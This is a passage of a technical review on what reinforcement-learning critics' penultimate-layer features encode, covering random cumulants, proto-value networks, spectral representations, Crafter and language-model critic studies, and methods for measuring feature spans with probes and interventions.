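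One experiment compared several kinds of random cumulants in a four-room maze, using five features and 30 random seeds. When there were enough cumulants, perpendicular ones gave the most accurate features under both Monte Carlo and TD training. Random sets of states, each with a cumulant of 1 inside the set and 0 outside, did worst overall under Monte Carlo training but well under TD training. Under TD training, unscaled cumulants drawn from a normal distribution did worst however many there were, and scaling each one to length 1 reduced the error.

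In a second experiment, also with 30 seeds, Le Lan and colleagues pre-trained agents on recorded data and then let them learn a task online, either in the four-room maze or in a sparse-reward version of Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They compared four kinds of cumulants: the top right singular vectors of a random policy's successor representation, normally distributed random numbers, random sets of states, and clusters of states with similar learned features. Pre-training sped up learning compared with DQN from scratch. The singular vectors and the clusters, the two kinds that reflect how the agent moves through the environment, worked best.

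### How many tasks a network can use

Proto-value networks show how useful features can be without any training on the main task. Farebrother and colleagues defined random sets of game images by thresholding the outputs of random networks, then trained a large network to predict how often a random policy would visit each set. This stage used recorded Atari games but ignored their rewards. They then froze the features and trained only a linear readout to play.

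On 46 games, this method did better overall than frozen features from random networks, imitation of the recorded players, self-prediction or random cumulants. In many games it was competitive with DQN, although it learned from rewards for only 3.75 million steps, not counting the recorded data, and DQN for 50 million. Because the features were frozen, they could not lose rank or receive gradients from an auxiliary head while the agent learned to play. Their advantage over the other frozen features must therefore come from what the readout could express with them and how easily it could learn to do so.

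The best number of tasks was surprisingly small. Farebrother and colleagues tested 0 to 100 tasks in five games, with networks of four widths. The narrowest networks did best with 10 tasks or fewer, while the widest, which were eight times as wide, did best with 50 to 100. Even with only a few tasks, wider networks scored higher than narrower ones. The results suggest that a real network learns much richer features for each task than the single direction the theory requires, and that tasks compete for the network's capacity.

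The choice of sets also mattered. In one test, a hash function assigned each image to a set at random, so two images that differed by one pixel could end up in different sets. This is the closest practical equivalent to independent random rewards. The resulting features were better than those of an untrained network but much worse than those learned from random-network sets, which tend to group similar images. Unlike a table, which could learn either kind of target equally well, a network benefits from targets that fit the way it generalises.

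Predicting the random policy's visits also worked much better than predicting the visits of a policy that tries to reach each set. But Rafiee and colleagues had found goal-seeking policies more helpful in four small environments. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that predictions about goal-seeking policies work less well at Atari scale because the values are overestimated and the recordings don't cover the necessary behaviour.

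### Features taken from the dynamics alone

Spectral representation methods drop the choice of cumulants and policies, and learn features from single transitions. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption that the transition probabilities and rewards have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ

where φ(s, a) holds the features of a state–action pair. Substituting these into the Bellman equation for any policy gives

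Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·[θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′)]

with the sum taken over all next states s′. The policy affects only V, which is inside the brackets, so the same features can express the action values of every policy.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent can also choose to stay in R. Moving from L and moving from R both lead to G, so these two choices have the same features. Staying leaves the agent in R, so that choice has different features. Such features distinguish two choices only if the choices lead to different places, whereas the eigenvectors of P under a fixed policy also depend on which choices that policy makes.

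With enough features, an exact decomposition always exists. In practice, the number of features is limited, and they have to be learned. One method shows the network a state–action pair and several candidate next states, and trains it to pick out the real one. Noise added to the candidates keeps the task from becoming too easy. A separate loss trains the features to predict immediate rewards, because learning from transitions alone does not guarantee that the reward is a linear combination of the features.

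Gao and colleagues do not let the critic's TD loss train this encoder. In some versions, however, the critic has trainable layers between the encoder and the final readout, so the activations of the critic's penultimate layer still depend on value learning. On simulated robots, the methods generally did better than standard agents without a learned model, especially when the dynamics were complex.

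*Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Li, 2026) introduces FaStR, which uses separate encoders for states and actions and multiplies their outputs entry by entry. FaStR does not use the critic's loss to train the encoders. The table compares its average scores over eight seeds with those of SAC; CTRL-SR, a spectral method with one joint encoder; and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model.

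| Task | Action dimensions | SAC | CTRL-SR | FaStR | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 6 | 885 | 898 | 899 | 933 |
| Quadruped, run | 12 | 884 | 910 | 941 | 919 |
| Humanoid, walk | 21 | 229 | 394 | 591 | 589 |
| Dog, run | 38 | 67 | 505 | 538 | 181 |

The spectral methods beat SAC by wide margins on the two most complex bodies. We can't conclude from this that keeping the critic's loss out of the encoder helps, because SAC also lacks the transition-based loss and uses a different learning algorithm. Testing this would require training the same spectral agent with and without the critic's gradient reaching the encoder. The comparison between FaStR and CTRL-SR is much better controlled, since both learn from the same kind of transition data and differ only in the form of the encoder. Their scores on the humanoid differ by almost 200 points.

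Wu and Li also shuffled the connections between the humanoid's actions and its joints to test whether the state features could be reused. They froze FaStR's state encoder and retrained the rest of the agent, which then scored 394 on the walking task. CTRL-SR reached the same score when retrained from scratch. The frozen features were still useful, but the agent did not recover the average of 591 that FaStR had scored on the original task.

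## What to expect when examining a trained critic

Someone examining a trained critic usually knows its training objective, which narrows down what the penultimate layer should contain. The table gives the expected span for a critic with d features and a fixed policy. M is the successor representation, the columns of G are the cumulants, and Ξ holds the states' training weights. The rows for many cumulants assume more independent cumulants than features.

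| Training objective | Expected span | How firm this is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value function, Monte Carlo | The value function, with near copies of it in the other features | Accurate predictions require the value function. The copies appeared in one maze, and regression theory predicts them under weight decay | Strong directions that training added but that do not follow the value |
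| One value function, TD | The value function, plus slowly changing functions while the critic is still learning | The slow part follows from equations for tables. Nobody has tested it in deep critics | Late errors that change sharply from one step to the next |
| Many cumulants, Monte Carlo | The top d left singular vectors of MG | A theorem for free features, which simulations confirm. Untested in deep critics | A span no closer to these vectors than an untrained network's |
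| Many cumulants, TD | The top d invariant subspace of MGGᵀΞ | A theorem rules out other limits in a special case, and simulations agree. Untested in deep critics | A span closer to the Monte Carlo prediction where the two clearly differ |
| Adversarial value functions | Their top d principal components | A theorem for free features. Pictures from one maze fit it, but nobody measured the distance | A poor fit to new adversarial value functions |
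| Immediate reward, alongside one value function | The reward function and the value function | Accurate predictions require both if the heads are linear. The other features can be anything | An accurate reward head whose output no linear readout of the features can match |

An ordinary PPO critic has one output, so it belongs in the first two rows, where the theory guarantees only that the features capture the value function. Anything else in its features may come from the initial weights, the architecture, the value functions of earlier policies, or other losses on the same layers.

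### Spans and single units

The theorems predict the subspace that a critic's features span, and many sets of features span the same subspace. For example, a critic in a four-room maze might learn one feature that is 1 in the left rooms and −1 in the right rooms, and another that is 1 in the upper rooms and −1 in the lower rooms. A second critic might learn the sum and difference of these features instead. The sum is 2 in the upper left room, −2 in the lower right room and 0 in the other two, so it looks like a detector for one room. Labelling the second critic's units by room is no more correct than labelling the first critic's units by left versus right and upper versus lower.

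The same problem affects dictionary learning, which describes activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It chooses directions to make this description sparse, so they need not match eigenvectors or singular vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, warns that dictionaries can also mislead when someone compares two versions of a model. Further training can rotate a direction, and current methods can't distinguish a rotated direction from a new one. In a critic, such a rotation may leave every prediction unchanged.

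Single units can still be meaningful. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose policy and critic shared a network with fixed random convolutional layers. One Pong agent used only three of the 64 units in the layer after these. Norton could separate activity that encoded value from activity that distinguished actions, and the fit to the value estimate had an R² of 0.993. But this result comes from one network, and the theorems in the table give no reason to expect it in others.

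Slowly changing features are easy to misinterpret. A feature that is high in one part of a maze and low in another might look like a representation of safety or progress, when it only reflects that the agent rarely moves between the two parts. One check is to train another critic on unrelated rewards under the same policy. If the same feature appears, it probably comes from the transitions or the network's design rather than from the original reward.

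### What a critic can leave out

A critic can predict value accurately without distinguishing between two states that have the same value, even if the difference matters to a person. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns the same reward for accepting a good part as for rejecting a defective one. Under the best policy, the value therefore depends on how many parts remain, not on whether the current part is defective. The most compressed features that perfectly predict this value don't distinguish good parts from defective ones. An agent with only these features would have to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

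Real critics keep more than this minimum, but they do specialise. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on the 16 Procgen games, first with one network shared by the policy and the critic, then with separate networks. The table shows how the estimated information in the features changed after the separation:

| Information about | Policy features | Critic features |
|---|---|---|
| The state's value | +37% | +41% |
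| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |

The large increase for consecutive states fits the view that critics encode transitions. It doesn't show that bootstrapping is responsible, because the values of consecutive states are related no matter how the critic learns them.

Information that is missing from the penultimate layer may still be present in earlier layers. To predict a value from an image, a network may first have to recognise an enemy and a weapon, then combine them into one number. Later layers can keep that number and drop the rest.

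A layer's rank can overstate how much information it contains, because a nonlinear layer can spread information over more linear directions without adding any. One of Norton's Pong agents had only five active units in its first fully connected layer, but 54 in the next. By one measure, the activations of that next layer varied in about ten directions, although they depended almost entirely on the outputs of those five units.

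The rank of the feature matrix limits what can be read out linearly. If the rank is 4, at least one of any five linear readouts is a weighted sum of the others. A dictionary may list hundreds of directions for that layer, but at most four of them are linearly independent. Effective rank is a less strict limit, because directions with small singular values may still carry information.

The hidden states of a language model's critic can have very low rank within a single response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. The median effective rank of its hidden states within a response was 4.33. (They used an entropy formula on squared singular values, so this figure isn't comparable with ranks from the 99% threshold.) When they sampled at least 128 continuations from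 points within a response, they also found that the true chance of success often changed sharply while the critic's estimate barely moved.

This critic did not bootstrap, because every token's target was the final reward. Li and colleagues point out that for a single response, the average squared error equals

(mean prediction − reward)² + variance of the predictions

If the reward is 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 at one token and 0.9 at another, the mean squared error is 0.325. This is the squared error of the average prediction (0.2025) plus the variance of the predictions (0.1225). Predicting 0.55 at both tokens would remove the variance term. This can't fully explain why predictions are flat across a response, since over enough responses the loss is still lowest at the true values. But long responses rarely pass through the same states, so the critic has little data to correct the flatness.

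Training on only three well-separated tokens per response raised the median rank to 5.63 and cut the error in the shape of the predictions by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points in the response. The expectations in the table assume accurate predictions, so anyone examining a critic should compare its outputs with averaged returns before interpreting its features.

### What a Crafter critic distinguished

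It is possible to learn what a critic distinguishes without opening it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a PPO critic after 10 billion steps of training in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and small rewards or penalties when its health changes. The researchers edited specific parts of an observation, such as the inventory or the visible water, left the rest alone and compared the predicted values:

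| Expected result | States or pairs tested | How often it held |
|---|---|---|
| A late-game inventory lowers the value, both early and late in the game | 10,000 | 89.1% |
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
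| Visible water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| A visible cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

The diamond result is the most informative because an agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and a critic that just associated diamonds with reward could ignore the pickaxe. If the four combinations were ranked at random, the expected one would rank highest 25% of the time.

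The results support the claim that the critic's predictions respond to these combinations in the expected way. Naderi and colleagues go further and conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, but a critic could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together usually precede a reward without representing how the agent's actions change the world. The diamond, iron and plant tests also used states just before the agent succeeded, so they don't show whether the critic recognises a diamond that is far away or hard to reach.

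The critic also misjudged some states. It usually valued a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe below one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. It seems to have used a fuller inventory as a sign that few rewards were left. All the results come from one training seed, and the researchers didn't examine the critic's activations, so the results don't show which layers hold these distinctions.

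### Measuring the features

The first step in examining the features themselves is to fix a set of states and use it for every critic in the comparison. A critic affects which states its agent visits, because the policy learns from the critic's estimates. In the experiments by Garcin and colleagues, the policy features contained 37% more information about value after the policy and critic were separated, even though value training no longer reached those features. They extracted almost the same share of the available information as before, but the agent was visiting states that contained more information about value.

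The next step is to compute the singular values of the features, with and without subtracting each feature's mean, to see how much of the spectrum comes from those means.

Then count the inactive units. This number can disagree with the spectrum, as Norton found in the game Breakout using the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4, while 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. Agents with fixed convolutional layers had 17 to 25 active units and a participation ratio of about 10 to 14. Agents that trained every layer had 51 active units but a ratio of only about 3.6. Counting units alone would have suggested that the second group had the more varied features.

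### Comparing the span with chance

In an environment small enough to list every state, one can now measure the normalised distance between the features' span and each subspace in the table. To interpret that distance, one has to compare it with the chance level of 1 − d/n. To see where this formula comes from, let P₁ be the projection onto a random d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of functions. No direction is special, so the average of P₁ must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of P₁ is always d, so that average is (d/n)I. For any fixed d-dimensional subspace with projection P₂, the average of Tr(P₁P₂) is therefore

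(d/n) × Tr(P₂) = d²/n

Dividing by d and subtracting from 1 gives the chance level. For the four-room maze, with 16 features and 104 squares, this is 1 − 16/104, or about 0.85. The standard deviation is about 0.01, so random spans nearly always score between 0.82 and 0.87.

A distance of 0.80 would therefore seem to be strong evidence of learning. But the constant function is a top eigenvector of every P, and almost any network can produce it. If both subspaces contain the constant function and are otherwise random, the expected distance is

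1 − (1 + 15²/103)/16 ≈ 0.80

It is better to remove the constant function from both subspaces before comparing them.

The number of states also matters. With 512 features and only 600 states, the distance expected by chance is 0.15, so a small distance would mean little. One can sample many more states or compare only the leading directions of the features.

An untrained network with the same design is a stricter baseline than a random subspace. Neighbouring states often look alike, so even random weights can produce features that change slowly as the agent moves. If the trained critic's features are no closer to the top eigenvectors than the untrained network's, there is no evidence that value learning moved them closer.

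For a critic built from a language model, the right baseline is the same model before critic training. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used less than 1% of the hidden units in a layer to predict whether a model would answer correctly, although they had not trained the model as a critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also reports finding value information in the hidden states of a language model acting as the policy. Finding such information in a language-model critic therefore doesn't show that critic training created it.

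### Seeds and checkpoints

Differences between random seeds can be as large as the effects being studied. Norton trained three Pong agents with the same settings and fixed convolutional layers, and they ended up with 5, 7 and 11 active units. Three agents that trained every layer all had 64 active units, but their participation ratios were 11.4, 12.6 and 29.1. The agent with the highest ratio played the worst of the three.

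Checkpoints show when a pattern appeared. In the agents with fixed convolutional layers, the set of active units settled within 15 to 30 million steps, but the agents did not begin to win more points than they lost until 35 to 105 million steps after that. A stable set of units therefore does not mean that learning has finished.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the state from a network's activations. Suppose a probe on the Crafter critic could predict whether the agent had an iron pickaxe. Barez and colleagues stress that this would show only that the information is present, not that the critic uses it. The probe might also rely on something correlated with the pickaxe, and in a critic the obvious candidate is the value itself. Testing the probe on states with nearly equal values would rule out reliance on value.

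Barez and colleagues also recommend simple probes and a control task in which the labels are random. If a probe is 90% accurate on the real labels and 85% accurate on the random ones, most of its success may come from its flexibility. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe can't extract.

Finding out whether the critic uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the predicted value changes. The penultimate layer is a poor place to do this, because in a critic with one output, one learns nothing about use that couldn't be read directly from the readout weights. For example, if a state's features are (3, 4) and the readout weights are (1, 0), the value is 3. Setting the second feature to 0 leaves the value at 3, even if that feature identifies the pickaxe perfectly.

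Interventions in earlier layers are more informative, because the rest of the network still has to process the change. One method removes the direction that the probe found. Another, activation patching, copies the activations along that direction from a state with a pickaxe to an otherwise identical state without one. If the critic uses this direction, the predicted value should move toward the value for the state with the pickaxe. If the prediction doesn't change, the critic may still use the information, since the network may hold another copy of it.

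A large effect from removing units also needs controls. Xu and colleagues set the 1% of units most important to their value probe to zero, in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Removing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%, and removing units important to an unrelated probe left it at 76.4%. These controls make it unlikely that removing any 1% of units would have the same effect. But Xu and colleagues caution that their value units may overlap with units whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could damage the model whatever they represent. A fairer control for a critic would remove random units with equally large activations.
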